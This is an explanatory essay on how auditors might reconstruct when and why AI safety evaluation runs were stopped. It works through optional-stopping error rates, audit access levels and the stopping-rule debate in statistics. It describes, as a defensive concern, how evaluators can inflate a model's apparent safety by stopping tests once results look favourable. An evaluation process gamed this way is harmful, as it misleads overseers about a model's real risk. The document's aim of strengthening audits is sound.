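# Reconstructing the stopping rules of AI safety evaluations from audit records

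## What a stopping rule is and why auditors need to know it

A stopping rule is the procedure that determines when data collection ends. It can be as simple as "make 59 attempts and stop", or it can depend on the results, as in "stop at the first success" or "stop once the figure is good enough to publish". Statisticians and medical researchers have argued about such rules for decades, because two studies can contain identical data but have ended for different reasons. The same problem arises in AI testing. Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous behaviour, publish the results, and increasingly let outsiders check them. Those outsiders usually arrive after the testing is over and work from records that may not show why it ended when it did.

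No published audit appears to have reconstructed the stopping rule of an AI safety evaluation from its log. The methods for doing so come mostly from statistics and medicine. The numerical example in this section is hypothetical.

### Evaluations, attempts and runs

A safety evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI model to learn whether it could or would cause harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early post by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several kinds. Some are automated sets of questions. Others place the model in a simulated computer system and ask it to find a hidden "flag". In others, experts probe the model by hand. Others test the safeguards meant to make a model refuse harmful requests.

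Evaluators count attempts, each of which is one try by a model at one task or prompt. Some documents call this a trial, including *Best Practice*, guidance issued in 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. A run is one execution of an evaluation, from launch to stop, and usually contains many attempts. The evaluator is whoever carries out the run, whether the model's developer or an outside body.

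A third-party auditor is independent of the developer and checks the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a combination of evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. Finding out how a developer decided to end a run is verification, because the auditor is checking how a reported number was produced and need not test the model again.

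Auditors work from the audit record, which is everything they can inspect: plans, configuration files, logs, timestamps, code history and reports. The International Network asks evaluators to keep much of this, including full logs of model inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the evaluation code. It also asks them to document the number of attempts per task and to label each log so that a reader can tell a debugging run from a final one. Its list does not include the reason a run ended.

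Those labels matter because the same guidance recommends starting with small runs, then alternating between debugging runs and larger ones until the evaluator trusts the set-up. A well-kept record will therefore contain several short runs whose results go unreported for good reasons, so an abandoned run alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

### A claim that depends on when testing ends

Optional stopping means looking at results while collecting data and using them to decide whether to continue.

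Suppose an evaluator sends harmful requests to a model and counts a failure each time the model complies. To claim with 95% confidence that the model complies less than 5% of the time, the evaluator needs a result with a p-value of at most 5%. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis being tested is true. In this example, it is the probability of getting a result at least as good as the evaluator's if the true compliance rate were 5%.

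The calculations below assume that every attempt has the same chance of failure and that attempts are independent, meaning that once the true failure rate is known, the outcome of one attempt doesn't help predict the next. Real evaluations often don't fully meet these assumptions. Ten attempts at one prompt tend to resemble each other more than attempts at ten different prompts, so they provide less information.

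With no failures, the p-value after n attempts is 0.95ⁿ. It is 0.0510 after 58 attempts, which is just too high, and 0.0485 after 59, which is low enough for the evaluator to make the claim.

If there is one failure, the evaluator needs more attempts to support the claim. The p-value is now the probability of either no failures or one failure anywhere in the run. At 92 attempts it is 0.0521. At 93 it is 0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² = 0.0085 + 0.0415, or 0.04998 before rounding, just under the 0.05 limit. With two failures, the evaluator can first make the claim at attempt 124, when the probabilities of zero, one and two failures are 0.0017, 0.0113 and 0.0365, for a total of 0.0495.

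An evaluator could commit in advance to any of these plans, making 59 attempts and passing the model only if it never fails, or making 93 and allowing one failure, or making 124 and allowing two. If the model's true rate is exactly 5%, the claim is false, and each plan would wrongly pass the model a little under 5% of the time. That frequency is the plan's error probability, or how often it would give a wrong verdict if somebody repeated it many times.

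Now take an evaluator who commits to none of them. This evaluator watches the results, stops at attempt 59 if the model has not failed, and otherwise carries on to see whether the claim comes good at 93 or at 124. The chances of a wrong pass accumulate:

| Run ends at | How the model passes there | Added chance of a wrong pass | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 59 | No failures: 0.95⁵⁹ | 4.85% | 4.85% |
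| Attempt 93 | One failure among the first 59 attempts, none in the next 34: 59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² | 2.63% | 7.48% |
| Attempt 124 | Two failures by attempt 93, at least one of them in the first 59, none in the last 31: 3,717 × 0.05² × 0.95¹²² | 1.78% | 9.26% |

In the second row, the failure must fall within the first 59 attempts, because otherwise the run would already have ended in a pass. The 3,717 in the third row is the number of ways to place two failures. Both can fall within the first 59 attempts (1,711 ways), or one can fall there and the other within the next 34 (59 × 34 = 2,006 ways).

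So by attempt 93, a procedure that looks like a 5% test at every step has a 7.5% chance of having passed a model that should fail. By attempt 124, the chance is 9.3%, and it keeps rising the longer the evaluator is willing to continue testing. If the evaluator also tolerates a third failure, the next threshold is attempt 153, and the chance of a wrong pass reaches 10.6%.

An evaluator can do this without being dishonest. Consider a much safer model, one that complies with only 1% of harmful requests. Under the fixed plan of 59 attempts, it passes just 55% of the time, because a single failure is enough to fail the evaluation. If the evaluator continues up to attempt 124 when necessary, the model passes 90% of the time. Continuing after one failure can feel like giving a good model a fair chance, and for a good model it is. But the extra attempts also make a model that isn't safe enough more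 likely to pass.

Different stopping rules can lead to identical reports, which makes an auditor's job harder. An evaluator who planned 93 attempts from the start and one who hoped to stop at 59 but continued to 93 could both report "one failure in 93 attempts." The usual p-value is 0.04998 in both cases. Only the error probability of the whole procedure differs, and calculating it requires knowing what the evaluator would have done if the results had been different.

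Other statistical measures can be calculated without knowing the stopping rule. One is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown quantity. If the one failure occurred at, say, attempt 30, a model with failure rate p produces that exact sequence with probability p × (1 − p)⁹² under either plan. This makes the data 8.9 times as probable at a rate of 1% as at a rate of 5%. A prior gives the probability of each possible rate before the data are seen. Weighting each prior probability by the likelihood of that rate gives the posterior, which is the revised set of probabilities. Someone who began by thinking that the rate was either 1% or 5%, with equal probability, would end with a posterior probability of about 90% for the 1% rate.

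### Stopping before the danger appears

The evaluator in the example kept going until they got the favourable result they wanted, but a run can also mislead by ending too soon. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in only one attempt in fifty. A run of 20 attempts will contain no success 67% of the time, and a run of 59 will contain none 30% of the time. The evaluator needs 149 attempts to bring the chance of missing the capability below 5%.

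Current practice leaves room for this. The AI Security Institute noted that expert probing by hand is so expensive that testers usually try each scenario only once. It also described a tiered approach that starts with quick automated tests and adds slower, more intensive ones if the results are concerning or surprising. This rule also depends on results. Like the optional stopper's rule, it extends testing after bad results and ends it after good ones, though here the added tests are more searching than the first ones. Its weak point is that the quick tests may miss a problem that the slower tests would then not be run to find. The institute named the possibility of false negatives in the lower tiers as an open scientific question.

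An evaluation run often ends because time runs out, and such a deadline is a stopping rule too. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tend to get days with a model, not weeks. Two of them, Apollo Research and the British institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper addresses access and time in general and does not discuss stopping rules. Unlike optional stopping, a deadline does not favour one result over another, but it can still leave a rare capability unseen. An auditor reading "no successes observed" would want to know how many attempts were made and whether the evaluator chose that number or ran out of time.

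### What auditors can see

How much of this an auditor could discover depends on access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send prompts to a model and read its answers, as a customer does. Developers' public reports often left out methodological details, and confidential contracts set the terms of the work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. An evaluator with that kind of access can run new tests but can see almost nothing of how the developer conducted its own.

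Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe what auditors would gain from better access. Each level is defined by how much confidence an audit can support and what the auditor still has to take on trust.

| Level | Length of audit | Records most relevant to a stopping rule | What the auditor still assumes | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
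| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Written statements by the company; limited internal information about one system | Company statements are largely true | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions; staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
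| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs; accounts of computing use; internal communications about safety | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | No wholly new method of evasion or unknown cryptographic flaw | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels do not mention stopping rules, so their relevance has to be inferred. At AAL-1, an auditor who asks why a run ended at attempt 93 would mostly have to accept the answer. Starting at AAL-2, the auditor can read some of the logs and repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations. According to the paper, audits at this level should catch cherry-picking of favourable results. A discarded run outside the sample would still escape notice. At AAL-3, such a run would be harder to hide because the computing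 time it used should appear in the accounts. Audits do not start at that level partly because of cost, which the paper roughly estimates at $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

Outside evaluators' access widened unevenly in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff can use internal systems roughly as the company's own risk assessors do, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but cannot veto its findings.

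OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors evaluation data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".

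Another of the four, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, has the arrangement most relevant to reconstructing stopping rules. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, in which Transluce's staff may examine selected internal evaluations of model alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. Someone could begin to work out from old transcripts when runs ended and what the results looked like at the time. However, OpenAI decides on any request for further access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

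Evidence of what evaluators intended is even scarcer. A decision to continue past attempt 59 may appear only in a conversation or a message between colleagues. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

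An auditor whose log shows one failure in 93 attempts therefore has to work out which stopping rule the evaluator followed and whether that rule affects the evidence. A dated plan deposited before the results were known (pre-registration) may identify the rule directly; without one, the auditor has to infer it from whatever the record contains. Statisticians who judge a result by the error probability of the procedure behind it say that the rule does affect the evidence, while those who judge by the likelihood hold that, in a case like this one, the 93 outcomes carry the same evidence under either stopping rule.

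## Twelve fruit flies and two stopping rules: the argument that intentions do not matter

Philosophers of statistics usually discuss stopping rules with a small example. A researcher wants to know what proportion of a fruit-fly population has white eyes. The rest have red eyes. She catches flies one at a time, notes each fly's eye colour and releases it, so one catch doesn't affect the next. She stops after catching twelve flies, nine white-eyed and three red-eyed, the last of which was red-eyed.

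Two plans could have produced this record. She might have decided to catch twelve flies, or to keep going until she caught a third red-eyed fly. The philosopher of science Samuel Fletcher uses these numbers in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (2023), adapting an older example by the statistician Leonard Savage.

### One record, two p-values

The hypothesis to test is that half the population has white eyes. For the p-value, a result counts as at least as extreme as hers if it leans at least as far towards white.

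Under the twelve-fly plan, a result is at least as extreme as the observed one if nine or more of the flies have white eyes. If the two eye colours are equally common, all 4,096 possible sequences of twelve flies are equally likely. Of these, 220 contain nine white-eyed flies, 66 contain ten, 12 contain eleven and one contains twelve. The p-value is therefore 299/4,096, or 0.073.

Under the other plan, she stops at the third red-eyed fly, so only the total number of flies varies. A result at least as extreme as hers is a total of twelve or more, which happens when at most two of the first eleven flies have red eyes. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven flies, one has no red-eyed fly, 11 have one and 55 have two, so the p-value is 67/2,048, or 0.033.

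A researcher who uses the conventional 5% threshold would reject the hypothesis under the second plan but not the first. The estimate of the proportion can change too. Maurice Bartlett gave the example of six successes in a hundred trials in a 1959 discussion published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and others, 1962). An estimate that is right on average over many repetitions is 6/100 if the researcher fixed the number of trials, and 5/99 if she waited for the sixth success. For the three red-eyed flies, the same formulas give 3/12 (25%) and 2/11 (18%).

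By contrast, the two plans give proportional likelihoods, meaning that one is a constant multiple of the other. Let θ stand for the true proportion of white-eyed flies. Any one sequence with nine white-eyed and three red-eyed flies has probability θ⁹(1 − θ)³, whatever the researcher planned. The twelve-fly plan allows all 220 orders of these flies, but the other plan allows only 55, because a red-eyed fly has to come last. The likelihoods are therefore 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³, and the first is four times the second at every value of θ.

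| | Stop at the twelfth fly | Stop at the third red-eyed fly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the result if half the flies have white eyes | 5.37% | 1.34% |
| Probability of the result if three-quarters do | 25.81% | 6.45% |
| Second probability divided by the first | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| p-value for "half have white eyes" | 0.073 | 0.033 |

The constant factor cancels in any comparison between hypotheses, so it doesn't affect the posterior. Under either plan, someone who began by treating every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally likely would end up 95.4% sure that white-eyed flies are in the majority.

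The p-values differ because they count results that never occurred, such as needing fifteen flies before stopping, and which results could have occurred depends on the plan. Katie Steele (2013), in *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference*, traces the dispute to these unrealised results, because only classical inference (the kind that relies on p-values and error probabilities) still takes them into account once the outcome is recorded.

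### The stopping rule principle

People who judge evidence by the likelihood generalise the fruit fly example into the stopping rule principle, under which the same data are the same evidence whichever uninformative stopping rule produced them. The word "uninformative" is important, and Fletcher's 2023 paper defines it exactly, roughly following a 1961 textbook by Raiffa and Schlaifer.

His definition starts by splitting the probability of a whole record into two parts:

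**P(record of n observations) = g × s**

The data-generating part, g, is the product of the probabilities of each observation given the ones before it. The stopping part, s, is the product of the probabilities that the researcher continued at each earlier step and the probability that she stopped after observation n, each given what she had seen by then. In general, s can depend on θ and on a stopping parameter φ, which covers whatever else determines when she stops, such as her budget.

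For the flies in the order she caught them, g is θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Under both plans s is 1, because a researcher following either one was certain to continue after each of the first eleven flies and stop at the twelfth. A third researcher who tossed a coin after every fly and stopped at the first head would have s = (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. This value is the same for every θ, so we learn nothing about eye colour from it.

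A stopping rule is uninformative about θ if it meets three conditions:

- The stopping part s does not depend on θ.
- Any value of φ can occur together with any value of θ.
- If θ and φ have probabilities, they are independent, so learning how the researcher decides to stop doesn't change what anyone should expect θ to be.

Fletcher then states the principle formally. Let c be any measure of how strongly data confirm one hypothesis, perhaps relative to another. Suppose two experiments with uninformative stopping rules end with data z and z′, respectively. If g(z) = g(z′) for every θ, then c must give both sets of data the same value for every hypothesis. The principle rules out only measures that treat these two sets of data differently, such as p-values, and doesn't require any particular measure of evidence.

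A stopping rule can depend heavily on the results and still be uninformative. Given one failure at attempt 30, the optional stopper in the earlier example was certain to continue past attempt 59 and certain to stop at 93, so s is again 1. The decision to stop used only outcomes already in the log.

Suppose instead that the evaluator stopped because a colleague was testing the same model on another machine and it had begun to comply with harmful requests. The decision to stop then depends on evidence missing from the log, and its probability depends on the model's true failure rate. Cutting a log short afterwards has the same effect. If the fly researcher had caught twenty flies, disliked the last eight and reported the first twelve, her record would look like the one above, but where it ended would depend on the flies she left out.

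The choice of a stopping rule may also be informative, because it can show what the experimenter believed beforehand. The statisticians James Berger and Robert Wolpert, who defend the principle, allow that someone might raise the prior probability of a hypothesis after learning that an experimenter chose a rule because she suspected the hypothesis was true. Steele makes a similar point about cases where one person runs the experiment and another assesses it. Fletcher replies that such a rule fails the third condition, so the principle doesn't cover it.

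An auditor who accepts the principle can therefore analyse one failure in 93 attempts without asking why testing ended at 93, but only if the log is complete and the stopping rule was uninformative. The auditor still has to check both conditions, because they depend on how the evaluator worked.

### Birnbaum's argument

The stopping rule principle follows from the broader likelihood principle, under which two results are the same evidence about θ whenever their likelihoods are proportional. If s doesn't depend on θ, changing the stopping rule multiplies the likelihood by a constant, so the evidence stays the same. Many statisticians reject the likelihood principle because it conflicts with p-values and other standard methods. But in 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that it follows from two principles that many of them found acceptable.

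A summary of the data is sufficient for θ if, once the summary is known, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on θ. Under the sufficiency principle, results with the same sufficient summary are the same evidence about θ. Under the conditionality principle, if a coin toss unrelated to θ decides which of two experiments to perform, the evidence is whatever the chosen experiment alone would have provided.

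Birnbaum's argument can be applied to the flies by supposing that the researcher tosses a fair coin to choose between her two plans, then gets nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones. Given that result, the probability that she was following the twelve-fly plan is 220/(220 + 55), or 80%, whatever the true value of θ. The counts are therefore a sufficient summary, and knowing which plan she followed adds no information about θ. By sufficiency, the result is the same evidence whichever plan the coin chose. Conditionality adds that the result under the chosen plan is the same evidence as if she had followed that plan without a coin toss. The same counts must therefore be the same evidence under either plan, even when no coin is tossed.

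Deborah Mayo, a philosopher who defends the use of error probabilities, argued in papers of 2010 and 2014 that the two steps can't be combined in this way. For someone who measures evidence by error probabilities, the steps use different standards to judge the fruit-fly result. In the sufficiency step, we judge it by the whole coin-toss experiment, so the p-value for both plans is the average of the two earlier ones, about 0.053. In the conditionality step, we judge it by the plan the researcher actually followed, so the p-value is 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan.

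Statisticians have not settled this. Philip Dawid replied that Mayo and Birnbaum meant different things by conditionality, and the philosopher Greg Gandenberger has published a new proof meant to avoid some objections to the old one. Birnbaum had given up both his conditionality principle and the likelihood principle by about 1970, because they conflicted with controlling the probability of seriously misleading results. Fletcher also rejected conditionality in a 2023 paper, for a related reason. Readers who already care about error probabilities have little reason to be persuaded by the proof, so supporters of the stopping rule principle have looked for arguments that don't assume a theory of evidence.

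### The argument from intentions

The best known of these arguments came from the British statistician George Barnard, and Savage recalled hearing it from him in the summer of 1952. When an experiment can stop at different points, its design is what the experimenter meant to do. That intention is "locked up inside his head", and those who have to judge the experiment can't know it, so on this view the evidence shouldn't depend on it.

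In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, Savage says that he was never comfortable with the argument and isn't advancing it, though later writers often quote the passage as if it were his own case for the principle. He accepted the argument's conclusion on other grounds, having at first thought it a scandal.

Barnard had also narrowed his position by 1959. He still thought the stopping rule irrelevant for choosing among hypotheses that each give definite probabilities to the data, but relevant for checking whether the data agree with a single hypothesis, with no alternatives in mind. His example was a researcher who vows to test for extrasensory perception until the results reach a significance level of one in ten thousand. Barnard would then consider how long the researcher took to reach that level, and would find the evidence very weak if it took a long time. Savage answered that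 the alternatives in this case were clear enough, because a subject with any such power would presumably score a little above chance. Testing whether a model complies with 1% or 5% of harmful requests is a choice between definite hypotheses, so Barnard would have thought the stopping rule irrelevant there.

A 1963 article by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage introduced the argument to psychologists. The three objected that classical methods make the experimenter's intentions crucial to interpreting the data. Researchers who gave up those methods, they said, could stop when they were tired, when the telephone rang, when the money ran out, or when they had a casual impression that the data already proved the point. They could even use a rule that is certain to be satisfied eventually, and so sample to a foregone conclusion. Mayo (2013) quotes them in *Who Is Allowed to Cheat* and replies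 that the effect of a stopping rule seems locked in somebody's head only to those whose methods can't take error probabilities into account.

In *Counting Experiments*, the philosopher Jonathan Livengood states the argument more tightly. Two experiments that differ only in their stopping rule differ only in what somebody intended, and a difference in intention alone doesn't change the evidence. So a difference in stopping rule alone doesn't change the evidence either. Mayo had objected in 1996 that intentions lie behind every feature of an experiment, including the number of observations, which nobody proposes to ignore. Livengood thinks a defender can answer this, because once the researcher has caught twelve flies the sample size is twelve, whatever she meant to do, whereas the stopping rule can't be read off the data in the same way.

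Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, two philosophers who defend Bayesian methods, sharpened the argument by imagining two scientists who run a trial together, each privately intending to follow a different stopping rule. By chance, the result satisfies both rules. In Livengood's version, the collaborators are pollsters. One plans to question 50 voters, and the other plans to continue until 19 say they support the liberal candidate. The fiftieth voter turns out to be the nineteenth supporter. A test of whether the candidate has half the vote gives a p-value of 0.0595 under the first plan and 0.0427 under the second. The pollsters asked the same people the same questions and kept one set of notes, so it seems odd that there should be two answers, or that the right one should depend on whose private plan counts.

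Livengood suggests resisting this argument by treating experiments as things people make, whose nature can depend partly on what their makers intend. A meteoroid that collisions have knocked into the shape of a statue isn't a statue, because nobody intended to make one. On this view, the pollsters may have carried out two experiments at once. Livengood calls some of his own support for this weak, and an auditor seems unlikely to rely on it.

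Fletcher (2019) argues in *Stopping Rules as Experimental Design* that one case in which the stopping rule makes no difference wouldn't show that it never does, and that the story doesn't establish even one case, because it treats an ambiguous rule as an irrelevant one. In practice, if several rules are plausible, an analyst can work out the result under each and report what the results have in common. She can also ask how the collaborators would have settled a disagreement. Colleagues of equal standing would probably have stopped as soon as either wished to, while a junior scientist would have deferred to a senior one.

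This works for the flies because every reasonable account of the partnership gives one of the two original p-values. Suppose one collaborator wanted twelve flies and the other wanted three with red eyes. If they would have stopped when either was satisfied, the p-value is 0.033. If they would have stopped only when both were, it is 0.073. Under either rule, the result is significant at the 10% level and not at the 2% level. At the 5% level, significance depends on which rule they would have followed. An auditor could treat the log with one failure in 93 attempts the same way, reporting an error probability just under 5% if the evaluator had planned 93 attempts and about 7.5% if the evaluator would have stopped at 59 after a clean run.

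Fletcher also denies that intentions are hidden. Criminal courts routinely establish what a defendant intended from the defendant's own account and the foreseeable results of their actions. People also infer intentions constantly in conversation. "Can you lift your feet?" is a question about mobility from a doctor and a request from someone vacuuming, and listeners rarely confuse the two. Psychologists have built questionnaires about intentions and checked the answers against later behaviour.

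He then suggests replacing the experimenter's "intention" with "experimental design" wherever it appears in the argument. The argument becomes the claim that the design of an experiment is locked up inside somebody's head, which is plainly false, because scientists publish their designs so that others can repeat the work. A stopping rule is part of the design and can be written down with the rest of it. Howson and Urbach had already answered this point by arguing that the colour of the experimenter's shoes is also a fact about the experiment, yet nobody needs to report it, so there has to be a separate reason for thinking that the stopping rule matters. Fletcher replies that the lack of such a reason wouldn't prove the rule irrelevant.

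Fletcher's examples show that intentions can be discovered, but an auditor may not be able to discover the intention behind a particular run. A court can compel witnesses and search correspondence, while an auditor may not be allowed to read the company's internal messages. A questionnaire depends on honest answers. If an auditor can't find out why a run ended, the audit has a gap, but the reason may still bear on the evidence, just as a deletion can do harm even if nobody can prove it happened.

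### The argument from deception

Jan Sprenger (2009) gave a more practical version of the argument in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*. He worried that experimenters can lie about their plans and nobody can catch them.

Sprenger imagines a researcher who tests whether a treatment succeeds half the time. She fixes 46 trials in advance and gets 29 successes and 17 failures, for a p-value of 0.052. She needs a p-value below 0.05 to publish. She could get it by changing a few failures into successes, but such fraud ends careers when discovered. Instead, she leaves the data alone and reports that she had planned to stop at the seventeenth failure, which lowers the p-value to 0.036. Sprenger argues that replications may one day expose invented data, whereas she "can never be charged for insincerely reporting her intentions".

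Sprenger concludes that a measure of evidence for public use should rest on things the public can check. Likelihood ratios qualify, since a false story about the stopping rule can't change them. He thinks stopping rules still matter before an experiment, when somebody has to decide how many patients to enrol and at what cost, but he claims they no longer matter once the data are in.

"Never" is too strong even for his own example. A researcher who stops at the seventeenth failure must end on a failure, but if 17 failures fall at random among 46 trials, the last trial is a failure only 37% of the time. In the other 63% of cases, the order of the trials would show that she did not stop at the seventeenth failure, if the record preserved that order.

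Fletcher (2019) replies with the same substitution as before, arguing that scientific communities use replication to find out when a reported design can't support the reported result. His example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed in the 1960s and 1970s to have detected gravitational waves. Weber shared his design and analysis plan, including his rules for when to start and stop recording and which outliers to exclude. Other groups tried and failed to reproduce his result. By 1977 he had lost all credibility in that field, though not for his other work.

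That case answers only part of Sprenger's argument. Weber hadn't hidden his design, and the replications showed that his result was wrong, not that he had lied about when he stopped. If someone repeated the 46 trials and found no effect, Sprenger's researcher could blame bad luck, as an honest one would. Replication is better at protecting readers from false conclusions than at identifying dishonest researchers. An auditor who can rerun a company's evaluation on the same model has that protection but may still not learn how the company arrived at its figure.

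If researchers had to declare their stopping rule beforehand in a timestamped plan, the researcher in the example could not have invented hers. Sprenger doubts that such declarations can work, because no plan covers everything that might end a trial, such as a lack of money, broken equipment or unexpected side effects in patients. If the stopping rule matters to the evidence, he says, then data from any trial that ended in an unplanned way have no clear meaning, and scientists would have to throw them out. Berger and Wolpert had already made the same point with the example of an experimenter who forgets to write the rule down and then dies.

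Fletcher thinks this asks too much of a plan, because an analyst needs only a reasonable estimate of how likely the experiment was to stop at each point, not a list of every possible interruption. If an accident unrelated to eye colour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the work before each fly, the probability of the twelve-fly record would fall by about 1% for every value of θ, and the analyst could safely ignore it. When the stopping rule is unknown, she can ask the experimenter's colleagues, compare the results under several likely rules, or repeat the experiment. Fletcher concedes that this takes more work than ignoring the rule, and he expects the saved work to appeal to practising researchers more than any other argument for the principle. It should also appeal to auditors, who have limited time and face logs with no stated rule. But his argument covers only interruptions that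 had nothing to do with the results. An evaluator may truthfully report running out of time on a run that they would have found time to extend if the model had done badly.

### Yudkowsky's "Beautiful Probability"

The argument reached the AI alignment community when Eliezer Yudkowsky retold it in a blog post, *Beautiful Probability* (2008), for readers of the essays around which the discussion forum LessWrong later grew. LessWrong reran the post for discussion in December 2011, with a notice that gives the original date as 14 January 2008.

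Yudkowsky takes his example from a 1990 paper by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a leading advocate of Bayesian methods. Two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals. One decided beforehand to stop after 100 patients. The other, who has staked his reputation on the treatment, decided to continue until the data showed a cure rate "definitely greater than 60%". Both stop at 100 patients with 70 cures. In the passage Yudkowsky quotes, Jaynes stipulates that neither would falsify data and asks whether we should draw different conclusions from the two experiments.

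For the first researcher, the p-value against a cure rate of 60% is 0.025. The second researcher's p-value can't be calculated, because the story leaves out what "definitely" means and how often he checked. His plan is also more troubling than the wait for a third red-eyed fly, because he stops only when the data favour his treatment. The likelihood is still the same for both researchers. Seventy cures in 100 are 8.7 times as probable at a true rate of 70% as at 60%.

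Yudkowsky's case rests on that last fact. He argues that the probability of the data, given how well the treatment works, doesn't depend on what the researcher was privately thinking. He finds it ironic that people whose results depend on private thoughts accuse Bayesians of being subjective. In his view, if two methods give different answers for the same data, at least one of them discards information or contains a mistake. He sees probability theory as a body of laws, like thermodynamics, that practical methods can approximate but not escape. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* (Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove, 2019) makes a similar argument using the example of a detective, who never revises his view of the clues because of when he stopped looking for them.

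Someone who cares about error probabilities can accept both calculations, because a p-value concerns how often a procedure misleads, and the two researchers followed different procedures. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply when he imagines statisticians defending a toolbox of methods for different jobs. He rejects it because he thinks a correct calculation must be consistent with all the others. The post doesn't discuss testing AI models.

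Its readers raised objections closer to the problems an auditor faces. One imagined twenty researchers with the second plan, of whom nineteen never reach their target and never publish, so the public sees only the one success. Another replied that this example brings in extra knowledge about unpublished trials, and that this knowledge, not the surviving researcher's intention, lowers confidence in the treatment. A commenter on LessWrong's own copy of *Beautiful Probability* wrote that, on the Bayesian view, the experiment that actually took place "screens off" the intentions of whoever ran it. In the rerun, someone asked about a researcher who discards some of his tests, and guessed that removing them only from the end would do no harm. That is true if he chooses the cut-off without regard to the discarded results, but if he chooses it because of them, he is selecting his data by outcome,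 as the researcher with twenty flies did.

One commenter pointed to the stipulation that neither researcher would falsify data. The researchers' different plans might have helped us judge only how far to trust their numbers, and the stipulation makes the plans irrelevant by settling that in advance. The commenter wrote that real readers have no such guarantee, and that researchers often have more freedom than people realise in deciding which data to count. A plan announced beforehand is then useful evidence about whether they have exploited that freedom, even for a Bayesian who thinks the plan has no bearing on the cure rate.

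## Sampling until the result is favourable: the argument that stopping rules matter

Critics of the stopping rule principle object that it permits what statisticians call sampling to a foregone conclusion. Suppose an experimenter measures something whose true average is zero. After every observation she tests the hypothesis that the average is zero, and she stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. She then reports the result as though she had fixed the sample size beforehand. If she keeps sampling long enough, she is certain to reject the hypothesis even though it is true. Yet under the principle her report is fair, because her decision to stop used only the data she recorded.

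### Why persistence pays

Suppose a researcher's measurements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. After n observations, she divides their sum by √n to get z. If the true average is zero, then for any n chosen in advance, z has a 5% chance of falling outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96, where the p-value is below 0.05. Testing after every observation gives her many chances to get a z outside that range.

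Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how quickly the risk of a false result grows with repeated testing. Until then, nobody could say how likely a false result was within, say, the first 50 tests. The middle column below gives figures for normal data, which Lakens, in *Sequential Analysis*, and Mayo (2018), in *Tour II: Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, reproduce between them.

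| Tests made | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 | The same chance if every test used fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | almost 100% |

The middle column rises more slowly because each test reuses all the earlier data. A z that was not significant after nine observations is usually still not significant after ten.

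The experimenter's chance of eventually getting a significant result still rises to 100%. Once she has a hundred times as much data as at an earlier test, the old observations contribute only a tenth of their former z to the new one, and the rest comes from new data. Each hundredfold increase therefore gives her roughly one more independent chance of at least 5%, and she can repeat this without limit. A stricter threshold only delays her, because z eventually passes any fixed limit, though this can take an astronomically long time.

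The evaluator who was willing to stop at 59, 93 or 124 attempts is in a similar position. Optional stopping increases the chance of a wrong pass most when the true rate is close to the threshold. If the model complies with exactly 5% of harmful requests, that chance rises from 4.9% to 9.3% over the three checks, and it would approach certainty if testing never ended. If the model complies with 10%, the chance rises only from 0.20% to 0.25%, because failures soon accumulate faster than further attempts can offset them.

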